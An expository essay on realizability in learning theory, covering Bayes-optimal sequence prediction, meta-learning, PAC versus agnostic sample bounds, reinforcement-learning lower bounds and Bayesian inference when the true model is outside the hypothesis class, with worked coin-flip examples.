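# Realizability and suboptimal learners: what model has a predictor acquired when it falls short of the optimum?

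## Optimal prediction and the two conditions for learning it

A sequence predictor assigns a probability to each symbol that could come next, given the symbols so far. Language models, which predict the next word or word fragment of a text, are the best-known examples, but the same theory covers a small program that predicts coin flips. When a neural network is trained to predict sequences from many sources, the best it can do is match the Bayes-optimal predictor, which has the lowest possible average error on that mix of sources. A network that matches it has a model of the world in a fairly clear sense. It predicts as a person would who started with a probability for each possible source and updated those probabilities correctly after every new symbol.

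Most trained networks predict well, sometimes very well, but fall short of the optimum. Researchers disagree about what model of the world such a network has. The disagreement matters in practice because different answers lead to different expectations about how the network will behave in situations its training did not cover. Much of learning theory avoids this problem by assuming realizability, which means roughly that the learner can represent the right answer. The term has two exact meanings that are easy to confuse, and distinguishing them requires some definitions.

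### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose a machine holds coins of every possible bias, where a coin's bias θ is its probability of landing heads. The machine picks one coin, with all values of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely, and flips it repeatedly. A predictor observes the flips but not θ. Each coin is a task, and the uniform distribution over θ is the task distribution. This distribution is also the prior for forecasting the flips, meaning the probabilities of the different biases before any flips are observed.

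Bayes' rule says how to revise the prior. After each flip, multiply the probability of every θ by the probability that this θ gave to the flip, then rescale so that the total is one again. The revised probabilities are the posterior. If four flips bring three heads and one tail, the posterior is proportional to θ³(1−θ). It peaks at 3/4, but it is broad, and a fair coin remains quite plausible. To forecast the fifth flip, average θ over this posterior:

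∫θ⁴(1−θ)dθ ÷ ∫θ³(1−θ)dθ = (1/30) ÷ (1/20) = 2/3

A forecast that averages over the posterior in this way is the posterior predictive probability. For the uniform coin, it is (h+1)/(n+2) after h heads in n flips, a formula Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. Here it gives (3+1)/(4+2), again 2/3. The formula is equivalent to adding one head and one tail to the observed flips, which keeps the forecast away from 0 and 1. After a single head, for example, it gives a probability of 2/3 for another head, while the observed frequency would give 1.

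The formula depends only on the numbers of heads and tails. Three heads followed by a tail lead to the same forecast as a tail followed by three heads, because the flips are exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a sequence does not depend on the order of its elements. The two counts are therefore a sufficient statistic, a summary of the past that keeps everything useful for prediction. Ten flips can produce 1,024 different sequences but only eleven different pairs of counts.

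### Why the mixture is the unique optimum

Whether the Bayesian forecast is the best one depends on how we score forecasts. The usual score in this field is log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor assigned to the symbol that occurred. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A forecast of 2/3 for heads has a loss of 0.405 nats if heads occurs and 1.099 nats if tails occurs. A predictor that assigned heads a probability of 1 has an infinite loss if tails occurs.

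The probabilities of successive symbols multiply, so their log losses add. The total loss on a whole sequence x is −log ρ(x), where ρ(x) is the probability that the predictor ρ gives to the sequence as a whole. Now write w(τ) for the prior probability of task τ, and τ(x) for the probability that τ produces x. The Bayesian mixture is

ξ(x) = Σ w(τ) τ(x),

with the sum running over tasks (an integral, for the coin). Its forecast for the next symbol, given the symbols so far, is exactly the posterior predictive.

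Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, characterised this mixture as the solution of an optimisation problem, and Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, gave the argument in a few lines. Begin with the average loss of any predictor ρ, over tasks and over the sequences they produce:

Σ_τ w(τ) Σ_x τ(x) [−log ρ(x)]

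The predictor never sees which task is running, so the term in square brackets does not depend on τ. One can therefore carry out the sum over tasks first, and that sum is the mixture:

Σ_x ξ(x) [−log ρ(x)]

Subtract the loss that the mixture itself would have had on the same sequences. What remains is the excess loss of ρ:

Σ_x ξ(x) log [ξ(x)/ρ(x)] = KL(ξ‖ρ)

This quantity is the KL divergence, the expected extra log loss from predicting with ρ when the data come from ξ. It is never negative, because ln y ≤ y − 1 for any positive y, with equality only at y = 1. Setting y = ρ(x)/ξ(x) and averaging under ξ gives −KL(ξ‖ρ) ≤ Σρ(x) − 1 ≤ 0, where the sum runs over the sequences that ξ can produce. The extra loss is zero only if ρ(x) = ξ(x) for all of those sequences.

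The optimal predictor is unique only on sequences that can occur. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) includes this restriction in its version of the theorem, where the optimum is unique only "almost surely" under the task distribution. If the machine held only two-headed and two-tailed coins, no sequence would contain both a head and a tail, so two optimal predictors could give different forecasts after seeing one of each. With the uniform coin, every finite sequence is possible, but training on sequences of ten flips still doesn't constrain the forecast for the eleventh.

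Two flips are enough to check the identity by hand. Under the mixture the second flip repeats the first with probability 2/3, so two heads and two tails have probability 1/3 each, while the two mixed orders have 1/6 each. A predictor that always says 1/2 gives 1/4 to all four. Its excess loss is

(2/3) ln(4/3) + (1/3) ln(2/3) ≈ 0.192 − 0.135 = 0.057 nats.

Calculating the excess directly gives the same figure, since the fixed forecast loses 1.386 nats on average and the optimum loses 1.330. All of the difference arises on the second flip, because 1/2 is the optimal forecast on the first. Over ten flips the excess grows to about 1.08 nats. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) uses the general form of this calculation, in which the KL divergence over a whole sequence is the sum, over its steps, of the expected divergence between the two next-symbol forecasts. If the excess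 is zero, the forecasts must therefore agree after every history that can occur. A small positive excess is an average, so it does not show after which histories the forecasts differ.

The same result applies to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) proves that when a network reads a whole dataset as its input, its training loss equals the expected KL divergence to the posterior predictive, plus a constant. This constant is the entropy of the data, or their unavoidable uncertainty. It is easy to calculate for coin flips, but nobody can compute it or the optimal predictor for natural text, so we cannot tell from a language model's loss how far the model is from optimal. Genewein and colleagues call this the main obstacle to extending their comparisons beyond artificial data.

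### How training leads towards the mixture

Meta-learning means training one predictor on sequences from many tasks, so that it learns to adapt to a new sequence without changing its weights. Ortega and colleagues gave the procedure as a short algorithm, and Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, restate it in four steps:

1. Reset the network's memory to a fixed starting state.
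2. Draw a task from the task distribution, for example a coin with a fresh bias.
3. Generate a sequence from that task, which the network forecasts symbol by symbol.
4. Change the weights slightly, in the direction that lowers the log loss on the sequence.

Training repeats the loop many times and then freezes the weights. After that, the network can adapt only through its memory, and this adaptation is called in-context learning. The memory is an internal state in a recurrent network and the input text in a transformer.

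The loop leads to a Bayesian predictor, even though no step in it computes a posterior, because the training data already reflect the posterior. Suppose the machine draws a million coins and flips each one four times. About 200,000 of them will show three heads. Compared with the machine's full stock, these coins lean towards heads, by exactly the amount given by the posterior. On a fifth flip, about 133,000 of the 200,000 will land heads. A network that minimises its log loss on such data must assign heads a probability of 2/3 at this point, because that is how often heads comes next. Ortega and colleagues describe the training samples as "implicitly filtered according to Bayes rule", and they present meta-learning as a way to turn a hard inference problem into regression, or fitting a curve to examples.

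The network must still learn which features of the past matter. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, with 20 memory cells, on 1,000 batches of 100 sequences of ten flips each. When they plotted its memory states in two dimensions, the states formed a grid that closely resembled the grid of possible head and tail counts. They note that the loss does not reward a compact memory, so a network may keep different internal states for histories that call for the same forecast, and training runs from different random starting weights can produce different internal mechanisms. Optimal networks can therefore differ internally, because the KL identity determines only their forecasts.

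In their 2025 restatement, Genewein and colleagues apply the same picture to large language models, whose training text comes from a vast and unknown collection of sources. On this reading, a language model goes through the meta-learning loop even though nobody designed the tasks. They also list reasons why such a model might not become a Bayesian predictor, including limited expressive power, limited data and imperfect optimisation.

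### Realizability and convergence

The KL identity covers all possible predictors, but a given network can implement only some of them, and training finds only one. Genewein and colleagues (2023) therefore state two conditions under which a meta-trained network behaves Bayes-optimally. Realizability requires that some setting of the network's weights yields the Bayes-optimal predictor. Convergence requires that training reaches such a setting.

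Realizability can also fail because a predictor lacks memory. A memoryless predictor's forecast may depend on the position in the sequence but not on the earlier symbols. For the uniform coin, its best strategy is to predict 1/2 every time, with the excess of 0.057 nats over two flips and 1.08 over ten. Genewein and colleagues prove more generally that if a class of tasks contains two whose predictions remain different, as those of any two coins of different bias do, no memoryless predictor can approach the Bayesian mixture on all of the tasks. The result would hold even for a universal function approximator, so making the network larger does not help. The same argument covers predictors that see only a fixed number of recent symbols, though a longer window should give a better approximation.

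Convergence is the harder of the two conditions to satisfy. A recurrent network with room for both counts may still fail to count correctly because training stopped early or the optimiser settled on a poorer solution. Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training finds the minimiser. They say the difficulty depends on the network, the shape of the loss as a function of the weights, and the tasks. Coin flips are easier to learn because so many histories share a forecast. For tasks without such symmetry, the number of distinct cases to learn grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

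The excess loss of a trained network splits accordingly:

excess loss = (loss at the best weights − optimal loss) + (loss of the trained network − loss at the best weights)

The first bracket is zero if the optimum is representable, and the second is zero if training has converged. Hülskamp and colleagues call the shortfall of the best weights approximation error. They divide the rest into estimation error, which comes from training on finitely many examples, and optimisation error.

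In practice, one can rarely make this division, because nobody knows the best weights of a large network, and for most realistic priors nobody can compute the optimal predictor either. Hülskamp and colleagues study prior-data fitted networks, which learn from synthetic tables to fill in missing values in real ones. For one prior, they approximated the optimum directly by running 24 chains of a sampling algorithm on every task. The network came close to this reference but was slightly worse. For priors where no reference is available, they trained several networks that differed only in random seed and training data, and compared their forecasts. Two networks that give different forecasts on data from the training prior cannot both be optimal. Some disagreement persisted as the networks grew, which they attribute to optimisation error, possibly with some approximation error. Agreement would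 not show that the networks are optimal, since they may share a mistake.

A predictor can therefore fall short of the optimum even when its performance is excellent, and the theory of the optimum does not describe the predictor that results. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compares small recurrent networks with exact Bayesian solutions and notes that one or both conditions may fail in more complex cases. It says that "further study is needed to understand the kind of suboptimal solutions" that meta-learning then produces. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, a review by Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), repeats both conditions and adds that with finite capacity and imperfect optimisation the match with the Bayesian mixture is typically approximate. Li and Teng (2026) still call the extension beyond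 exact realizability and perfect optimisation "an important open direction".

### The other meaning of realizability

Realizability of the predictor, the condition just described, concerns the network's weights. Much of the literature instead uses the word for realizability of the environment, which is the assumption that the process generating the observations is in the agent's hypothesis space. *Embedded World-Models*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the word in this sense. Alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), described non-realizability as a learner searching a space of hypotheses, none of which describes the real world, because the world is more complex than any model could capture. Ortega and colleagues use both senses within a few pages, for the true source being among the hypotheses and, in a footnote, for the minimiser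 being among the functions the network can compute.

During meta-learning, every training sequence comes from a task in the prior, so the environment is realizable by construction, at least for the Bayes-optimal predictor. Realizability can fail once the predictor is given sequences from tasks outside the prior.

Suppose a network has learned Laplace's formula perfectly, so that its weights express the optimal predictor for the uniform coin, and it is then given flips from a device that alternates heads and tails forever. The prior contains only coins with a fixed bias and independent flips, so it does not include this device. After each even number of flips, the forecast is exactly 1/2. After each odd number, it slightly favours the side that has just come up, which is the wrong one. The device is perfectly predictable, yet the network never assigns the correct next symbol a probability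 above 1/2. Alternating sequences do occur in training. A run of ten strictly alternating flips that starts with heads turns up about once in 2,772 training sequences, but the coins that produce these runs alternate by coincidence. Adding alternating devices to the task distribution would change the network's forecasts, whereas more training on the same coins would not.

Hülskamp and colleagues separate the two kinds of failure. One part of a deployed network's error is its distance from the optimal predictor for its own prior, which is the only part that training controls. Another part, which they call prior error, arises when the tasks in deployment differ from those in the prior. For tasks that the prior cannot generate, they leave the distance from the optimal predictor undefined, because there is no posterior predictive to compare the network with.

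The opposite case is the memoryless predictor facing a coin of bias 0.7. Such coins belong to the family on which it trained. (A uniform prior gives probability zero to any one exact value, but it covers every neighbourhood of that value, and Genewein and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, do not count an unseen bias as a new kind of task.) Laplace's formula would converge to 0.7 as the flips accumulated. The memoryless predictor keeps predicting 1/2 for as long as the flips continue, and loses about 0.082 nats per flip relative to predicting with the true bias. It lacks memory, so new tasks would not help. The environment is realizable in the sense that its bias is on the list that defines the optimal predictor. It is much less clear whether the bias is on any list of the memoryless predictor's own, since its forecasts never change and so give no sign that it weighs one bias against another.

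## What learning theory gains by assuming realizability

Learning theorists assume realizability because it makes learning easier, though how much easier depends on the problem. The simplest setting is classification, in which a learner receives inputs labelled 0 or 1 and must then label new inputs correctly. The learner's hypothesis class is the set of labelling rules it considers, and realizability means that one of these rules labels every input correctly.

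### Learning when one hypothesis is perfect

In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) made this assumption part of the definition of learning. An unknown rule from the class labels all the data, and the inputs come from a distribution unknown to the learner. The learner must run in a feasible amount of time and return a rule that is probably wrong on only a small fraction of inputs from the same distribution. Later writers named the model probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. "Approximately" refers to a permitted error ε, and "probably" to a permitted chance δ that an unrepresentative sample leads the learner to exceed ε. The guarantee must hold for every distribution and every rule in the class.

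Conjunctions, among the simplest rules that Valiant proved learnable, show how assuming realizability helps. Suppose the rule is "has feathers and cannot fly", and the learner knows only that it requires some items from a long list of properties and their negations. The learner starts with the whole list as conditions and drops a condition whenever a positive example violates it. It never drops a condition that belongs to the true rule, because all positive examples satisfy those conditions. If the data could contain errors, a single mislabelled example might make the learner drop a true condition permanently.

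The number of examples needed is easy to derive when the class is finite. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, consider a learner that returns any rule that fits all m training examples. Realizability ensures that at least one such rule exists. The learner fails only if it returns a bad rule, meaning one whose true error exceeds ε. A bad rule fits one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, so it fits all m with probability at most

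(1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm).

A class of |H| rules has at most |H| bad ones, so the probability that any of them fits the whole sample is at most |H|e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

m ≥ ln(|H|/δ) / ε.

For 1,000 rules, an error of 0.01 and a confidence of 95% (δ = 0.05), the formula gives 991 examples. A rule with an error above 1% has less than one chance in 21,000 of fitting all 991. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules, so a million rules would need 1,682.

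### Learning when every hypothesis may be wrong

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use the example of predicting whether a papaya is tasty from its colour and softness. Two papayas of the same colour and softness can taste different, in which case no rule based only on these properties can predict both correctly.

Without any assumption, though, no learning algorithm can guarantee a low error. A no-free-lunch theorem in the same textbook shows that, for any algorithm whose sample is smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a perfectly predictable labelling on which it has at least a one-in-seven chance of an error of 1/8 or more. This is because at least half of the inputs are missing from the sample, and the labels in the sample are compatible with every possible labelling of the missing inputs.

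In *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* (1994), Kearns, Schapire and Sellie therefore used a relative standard of success. An agnostic learner must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule whose error is at most ε above that of the best rule in a chosen class. If the best rule is wrong 30% of the time and ε is 0.01, an error of 31% is a success. They chose the word "agnostic" because the designer of the algorithm gives up the belief that nature has a simple explanation. Their model closely follows David Haussler's earlier work on how many examples such learning needs, but they were mainly interested in computing time.

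Their framework also distinguishes the two meanings of realizability, because it specifies the processes that may generate the data separately from the rules the learner may return. In Valiant's original model, a single class defines both.

The agnostic sample bound needs a different argument, because the best rule now makes mistakes too and a single mistake rules nothing out. The learner has to compare error rates. The standard approach is to take a sample so large that every rule's observed error is close to its true error, a property known as uniform convergence. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed error of one rule on m examples differs from its true error by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−2mt²). For the whole class, the probability is at most |H| times as large. If every observed error is within ε/2 of the true one, then the rule h with the lowest observed error satisfies

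true error of h ≤ observed error of h + ε/2 ≤ observed error of the best rule + ε/2 ≤ true error of the best rule + ε.

Setting t = ε/2 and requiring a failure probability of at most δ gives

m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / ε².

With the same 1,000 rules, error margin and confidence, this comes to 211,933 examples, about 214 times as many as before. The extra 1/ε multiplies the number by 100, and the constants multiply it by about 2.1.

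The extra 1/ε arises because measuring a frequency takes more data than finding a counterexample. If a rule is wrong 1% of the time, the first counterexample appears after about 100 examples on average. To tell an error rate of 30% from one of 31%, the learner needs an accurate estimate of both, and chance variation in an observed rate shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. After 991 examples, an observed rate of 30% has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, which is larger than the one-point difference. After 211,933 examples, it is about 0.1 points. Halving ε doubles the number of examples needed in the realizable case and quadruples it in the agnostic case.

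Li, Wang and Ye (2025), in *Private Realizable-to-Agnostic Transformation with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, cite a lower bound that matches the agnostic upper bound up to logarithmic factors, so agnostic learning does require about 1/ε² examples in the worst case. The gap between the two formulas, which are both upper bounds, is therefore not just the result of a loose proof. The number of examples also grows in proportion to the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way, which measures the size of infinite classes too. The gap narrows if the best rule is nearly perfect, because error rates close to zero vary less by chance.

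These bounds are not very informative about large neural networks. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a rough version for any model with d parameters stored as 64-bit numbers. For a network with a million weights and ε = 0.01, this version requires more than a trillion examples, though networks of that size often predict well after far fewer. The bounds also assume that the loss has a fixed range, but log loss has no upper limit when a confident forecast is wrong.

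### Converting a realizable learner into an agnostic one

Agnostic learning needs more examples, but for two-label classification it is possible whenever realizable learning is. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Realizable Learning is All You Need*, proved this with a method that turns any realizable learner into an agnostic one in three steps:

1. Draw a set of unlabelled inputs and a separate set of labelled examples.
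2. Label the unlabelled inputs in every way that some rule in the class would label them. Run the realizable learner on each version and collect the rules it returns.
3. Return the collected rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the labelled examples.

One of the versions in step 2 has the labels that the best rule in the class would give. Realizability therefore holds for that version, so the learner will probably return a rule that agrees with the best one on all but a fraction ε/2 of inputs. Nobody knows which version this is, but step 3 only has to pick a good rule from a finite list, and the argument for finite classes covers that.

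If the realizable learner needs n examples for an error of ε/2 and a failure probability of δ/2, the method uses n unlabelled inputs and on the order of (n + ln(1/δ))/ε² labelled ones. For ordinary classification, this roughly matches the standard agnostic bounds. The method needs far more computation, however, because n inputs can have up to 2^n labellings. A small VC dimension reduces this number, but a class of dimension 10 can still label 1,000 inputs in up to about 2 × 10²⁴ ways. In the example with 1,000 rules, step 2 needs about 2,120 unlabelled inputs and at most 1,000 runs.

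A fast general conversion is impossible unless P = NP, meaning that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Hopkins and colleagues give the example of halfspaces, rules that separate the two labels with a flat boundary. Finding a halfspace that fits the data is easy if a perfect one exists, but if none does, finding a nearly best one is NP-hard. Kearns and colleagues had already given evidence that even conjunctions, which Valiant's learner handles easily, are hard to learn agnostically. For such classes, assuming realizability moderately reduces the number of examples needed and greatly reduces the computation.

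The equivalence between realizable and agnostic learnability can also fail when there are infinitely many possible labels. Hopkins and colleagues describe a class in which every label encodes the entire rule that produced it. One noiseless example identifies the rule, but a little noise removes that information and makes agnostic learning impossible.

### Where the assumption matters more

In interactive learning, the learner chooses which labels to ask for instead of taking whatever examples arrive, and realizability can reduce the number of queries exponentially. Katz-Samuels, Mason and colleagues (2021) study a fixed pool of n inputs in *Practical, Provably-Correct Interactive Learning in the Realizable Setting*. For one class of rules, an algorithm that assumes realizability finds the right rule with on the order of log n queries. Any agnostic algorithm needs on the order of √n queries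 for at least one rule in the class, even though realizability holds there. For a million inputs, ignoring constants, that is about 20 queries versus 1,000.

They found an even larger gap for finding the lowest-scoring item in a pool. For some classes of scoring functions, a fixed number of queries is enough if the scores match one of the functions exactly. If a single item may deviate, an algorithm may need to query nearly the whole pool. Suppose, for example, that every function gives item 1 a score that encodes which item is lowest. An algorithm that assumes realizability reads this score and stops. But if one item may deviate, any of the others could have a lower score, so the algorithm has to check them.

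Some classes show no such gap. Katz-Samuels and colleagues note that agnostic algorithms already match the best realizable ones for thresholds, which assign one label up to some point in a sequence and the other label after it. Relying on realizability is also risky. An algorithm that searches for a threshold by repeated halving discards half of the remaining candidates after each label, so one wrong label can permanently exclude the best threshold.

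In reinforcement learning, a realizability assumption that looks strong may still not be enough. An agent chooses actions in a series of states and collects rewards over H steps. The optimal action value q*(s, a) is the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. An agent that knows q* can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest value. Linear realizability of q* means that

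q*(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ,

where φ(s, a) is a known list of d features and θ an unknown list of d weights. If the agent could observe q* directly and without noise, d suitable observations would determine θ. It observes only rewards, however, and how these relate to q* depends on what the optimal actions are later on.

Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that this assumption does not make learning efficient. In the worst case, an agent needs a number of queries exponential in d or H, even with a simulator that lets it test any action in any state. In their construction, the agent chooses from a very large set of actions whose feature vectors are almost perpendicular, and θ is one of these vectors. The action with that vector is the best, and the others look nearly alike, so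 trying them reveals little about θ. Random rewards arrive only at the last step, where the best action's advantage is exponentially small.

Stronger assumptions make learning efficient. If the action values of every policy (a rule for choosing actions) are linear in the features, a learner needs only a polynomial number of queries. If they are linear only up to an error ε, Weisz and colleagues report that efficient algorithms can get within about √d·ε of the optimum, but getting within a constant multiple of ε takes exponentially many queries. They also cite an earlier result that in fully deterministic environments, linearity of q* alone is enough for an agent to learn while choosing suboptimal actions at most d times.

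Even an agent with enough data may need too much computation. According to *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), in some settings linear optimal values allow learning from few samples but not in a feasible amount of time. The result assumes that randomised algorithms cannot quickly solve every problem in NP.

In *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability*, Karimi and Tan (2025) studied an intermediate assumption, that the action values are linear for every policy in a given set. For one natural set, they showed that it is NP-hard to find a policy whose total reward is within 0.05 of the best in the set.

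### Three sources of error

The sample bounds for finite classes assume a learner that always finds the rule with the best fit to its data. A trained network may not find it. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David divide a learner's shortfall into approximation error and estimation error, and Léon Bottou and Olivier Bousquet added optimisation error for learners that stop short of the best fit. In terms of expected loss on new data, the three parts are:

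- **Approximation error:** the loss of the best hypothesis in the class minus the optimal loss.
- **Estimation error:** the loss of the hypothesis that best fits the training data minus the loss of the best hypothesis in the class.
- **Optimisation error:** the loss of the trained learner minus the loss of the hypothesis that best fits the training data.

Approximation error comes from limited capacity. All of the memoryless coin predictor's excess loss is approximation error, since neither more data nor longer training would reduce it.

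Estimation error comes from limited data. Suppose a predictor can store a separate forecast for every pair of head and tail counts and trains on 1,000 sequences from the machine with coins of every bias. About 200 of these sequences will have three heads in the first four flips. The forecast that best fits the data is the frequency of heads on the fifth flip among those 200, which typically differs from the optimal 2/3 by about 0.03. This error adds an average of about 0.0025 nats to the expected log loss each time this case comes up. More sequences would reduce this excess loss, but a larger memory would not.

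Optimisation error comes from incomplete training. A predictor that stores its forecasts would have this error if training stopped while they were still close to their starting values. The error can be negative, because stopping early sometimes keeps the learner from fitting the noise in its sample.

A larger class lowers the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error, since it contains more rules that could fit the sample by chance. Optimisation error can remain large even with ample capacity and data. In Valiant's example, a small circuit can compute a cipher's encryption function for a fixed key, so the class of small circuits contains the right answer. But if the cipher is secure, no feasible algorithm can learn the function from examples. In the terms used for meta-trained networks, realizability would hold but convergence would fail.

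### What a bound on the loss leaves open

Assuming realizability also lets us identify, at least approximately, which hypothesis the learner has acquired. If one rule is right about every input, a learner with a 1% error rate agrees with that rule on 99% of inputs, and any two such learners agree with each other on at least 98%.

An agnostic guarantee doesn't imply that the learned rule agrees with the best rule on most inputs. Suppose the best rule is wrong on 30% of inputs and the learner returns one that is wrong on 31%. If the two rules make their mistakes on different inputs, they disagree on 61% of all inputs, but the learner still meets the guarantee for ε = 0.01. The guarantee also doesn't restrict where the mistakes fall. The extra 1% might be spread evenly or come from one rare kind of input on which the learner is always wrong.

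A learner's behaviour is still less constrained outside its hypothesis class, even if it does well in every environment inside the class. The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* illustrates this with an agent that can take a good or a bad action at every turn. Its hypothesis class contains only bandits, environments in which each observation depends only on the latest action. One possible policy takes the bad action as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1, then switches permanently to the good action once the pattern breaks. In a bandit with evenly random observations, this policy takes the bad action only twice on average. For a long-lived agent, the resulting loss is negligible, as it is in every other bandit. But in an environment that always alternates, like the device on which Laplace's formula failed, the policy takes the bad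 action forever.

Adding the alternating environment to the class does not solve the problem, because a policy can have the same flaw for another regular sequence that the class leaves out. The essay's author concedes that the example is contrived and asks why training would ever produce such a policy. A bound on the loss is not enough to answer this, since the flawed policy does almost as well as the sensible one in every environment in the class. The answer depends on how training selects among hypotheses with nearly equal losses.

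## Bayesian updating when the truth is not among the hypotheses

Bayes' rule determines how a learner selects among hypotheses, so we can work out what the learner does when all of them are false. The natural comparison is with a learner whose prior includes the truth.

### When the truth has positive prior weight

If the prior gives the true process μ a weight w, then the probability the mixture ξ assigns to any sequence x is a sum that includes the term w·μ(x), so ξ(x) ≥ w·μ(x). The mixture's log loss on x therefore exceeds that of the truth by at most ln(1/w). For a weight of one in a million, this bound is 13.8 nats, however long the sequence. A lasting error at every step would eventually push the excess above this bound, so the forecasts have to approach the true probabilities.

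David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general theorem in 1962, which QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* sets out in full. The theorem requires absolute continuity, which means that any event with positive probability under the truth must also have positive probability under the learner's mixture. If this holds, the learner's forecasts merge with the truth, so that the largest gap between the two probabilities of any future event, however distant, shrinks to zero with probability one. The proof tracks the ratio between the probabilities that the truth and the mixture give to the data so far. This ratio converges to a positive limit, and the remaining disagreement between the truth and the mixture about the future is proportional to how far the ratio can still be expected to move.

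*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies the theorem to the question of whether all ravens are black. If they are, and the true process has positive weight, the learner's probability that every future raven will be black approaches one, even though it has seen only finitely many ravens at any point.

Absolute continuity is sufficient for good forecasts of the next symbol, but not necessary. A uniform prior gives probability zero to any exact bias, though not to its neighbourhood, so the theorem doesn't cover a coin with bias 0.65. Laplace's forecasts still converge to 0.65. QuantEcon simulates two learners whose initial forecasts for heads are 0.11 and 0.89. As they watch such a coin, both forecasts approach 0.65.

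*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) applied the idea to infinitely repeated games. Each player starts with beliefs about the other players' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule and plays to maximise its own expected payoff. If the beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually in use, the players learn to predict each other, and play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain by changing strategy alone. One way to meet this condition is for each prior to contain a grain of truth, meaning that it gives any positive weight to the opponents' actual strategies. The essay *fixed points in mortal population games* calls this requirement "very strict". The opponent is also a learner, so its strategy depends on its beliefs about the first player, and a prior over simple strategies will usually leave it out.

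### What "nearest" means

When every hypothesis is false, the data still favour some over others. Suppose the observations are independent draws from a distribution P. The log of the posterior odds between hypotheses A and B is the log of their prior odds plus one term, ln[A(x)/B(x)], for each observation x. By the law of large numbers, the average of these terms approaches

KL(P‖B) − KL(P‖A).

If hypothesis A has a smaller KL divergence from the truth than hypothesis B, the posterior odds of A over B grow exponentially, whatever the prior odds were. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence. Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart extended the result to infinite-dimensional models and gave a rate of concentration in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006).

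Both results need stronger regularity conditions than are needed when the model is correct. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples where it is not enough for the prior to put weight close to the nearest hypothesis. The data must also have stable frequencies. If they come in runs of doubling length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on), Laplace's forecast swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. At the end of each run, it gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that just came up, but the next run is twice as long and consists entirely of the other side.

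Even when the posterior does settle on the nearest hypothesis, "nearest" refers only to expected log loss. Suppose 49.5% of days in some town are dry, 49.5% are rainy and 1% bring snow. Hypothesis A assigns probability 50% each to dry and rainy days, and one in a billion to snow. Hypothesis B assigns 70% to dry days, 29% to rain and 1% to snow. A's probabilities are all within one percentage point of the truth, while B's are off by about 20 points for both dry and rainy days. But each snowy day adds 20.7 nats to A's log loss, so A's divergence from the truth is 0.151 nats, against 0.093 for B. After 10,000 days, B's total log loss is lower by about 580 nats on average, and a Bayesian learner is practically certain of B, even though A would be better for deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

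*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) attributes this sensitivity to log loss, which grows without limit as the probability assigned to the observed outcome approaches zero. Removing one outlier, or slightly changing how a model treats extreme values, can therefore lead to a very different conclusion. More data gradually reduces the influence of a poor prior, but generally not the effect of a wrong model.

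### A fair coin and two biased hypotheses

Two hypotheses can also be equally close to the truth. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only the biases 0.3 and 0.7 and starts with equal weights. Each head multiplies the odds of 0.7 against 0.3 by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3, so the log-odds move up or down by ln(7/3) = 0.847 nats per flip. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the log-odds follow a random walk with no drift. Their standard deviation after n flips is 0.847√n, or about 85 nats after 10,000 flips.

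At that point there is a 96% chance that the learner gives one of the two false hypotheses a probability above 99%. The median distance from even odds is 57 nats, or odds of more than 10²⁴ to one. But the log odds follow a random walk that keeps returning to zero, though the waits can be enormous, so a learner that watched forever would switch which hypothesis it favors infinitely often.

Settling on either hypothesis increases the learner's loss. A forecast of 0.7 for a fair coin loses 0.780 nats per flip on average, which is 0.087 more than the 0.693 lost by a forecast of 1/2. A predictor that ignored the data and always gave the two hypotheses equal weight would forecast 1/2 and have no excess loss. Over 10,000 flips, the Bayesian learner's expected excess loss is about 839 nats.

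The guarantee for Bayes' rule still holds. The Bayesian mixture gives every sequence at least half the probability that the better hypothesis gives it, so its total loss exceeds that hypothesis's by at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats. This is true whatever process generates the data. Like an agnostic learner's guarantee, it compares the learner with the best member of a class. On average, the learner even does better than either hypothesis alone, since each has an expected excess of 872 nats. But a constant equal mixture is not a member of the class, so the guarantee does not limit how far the learner can fall short of it.

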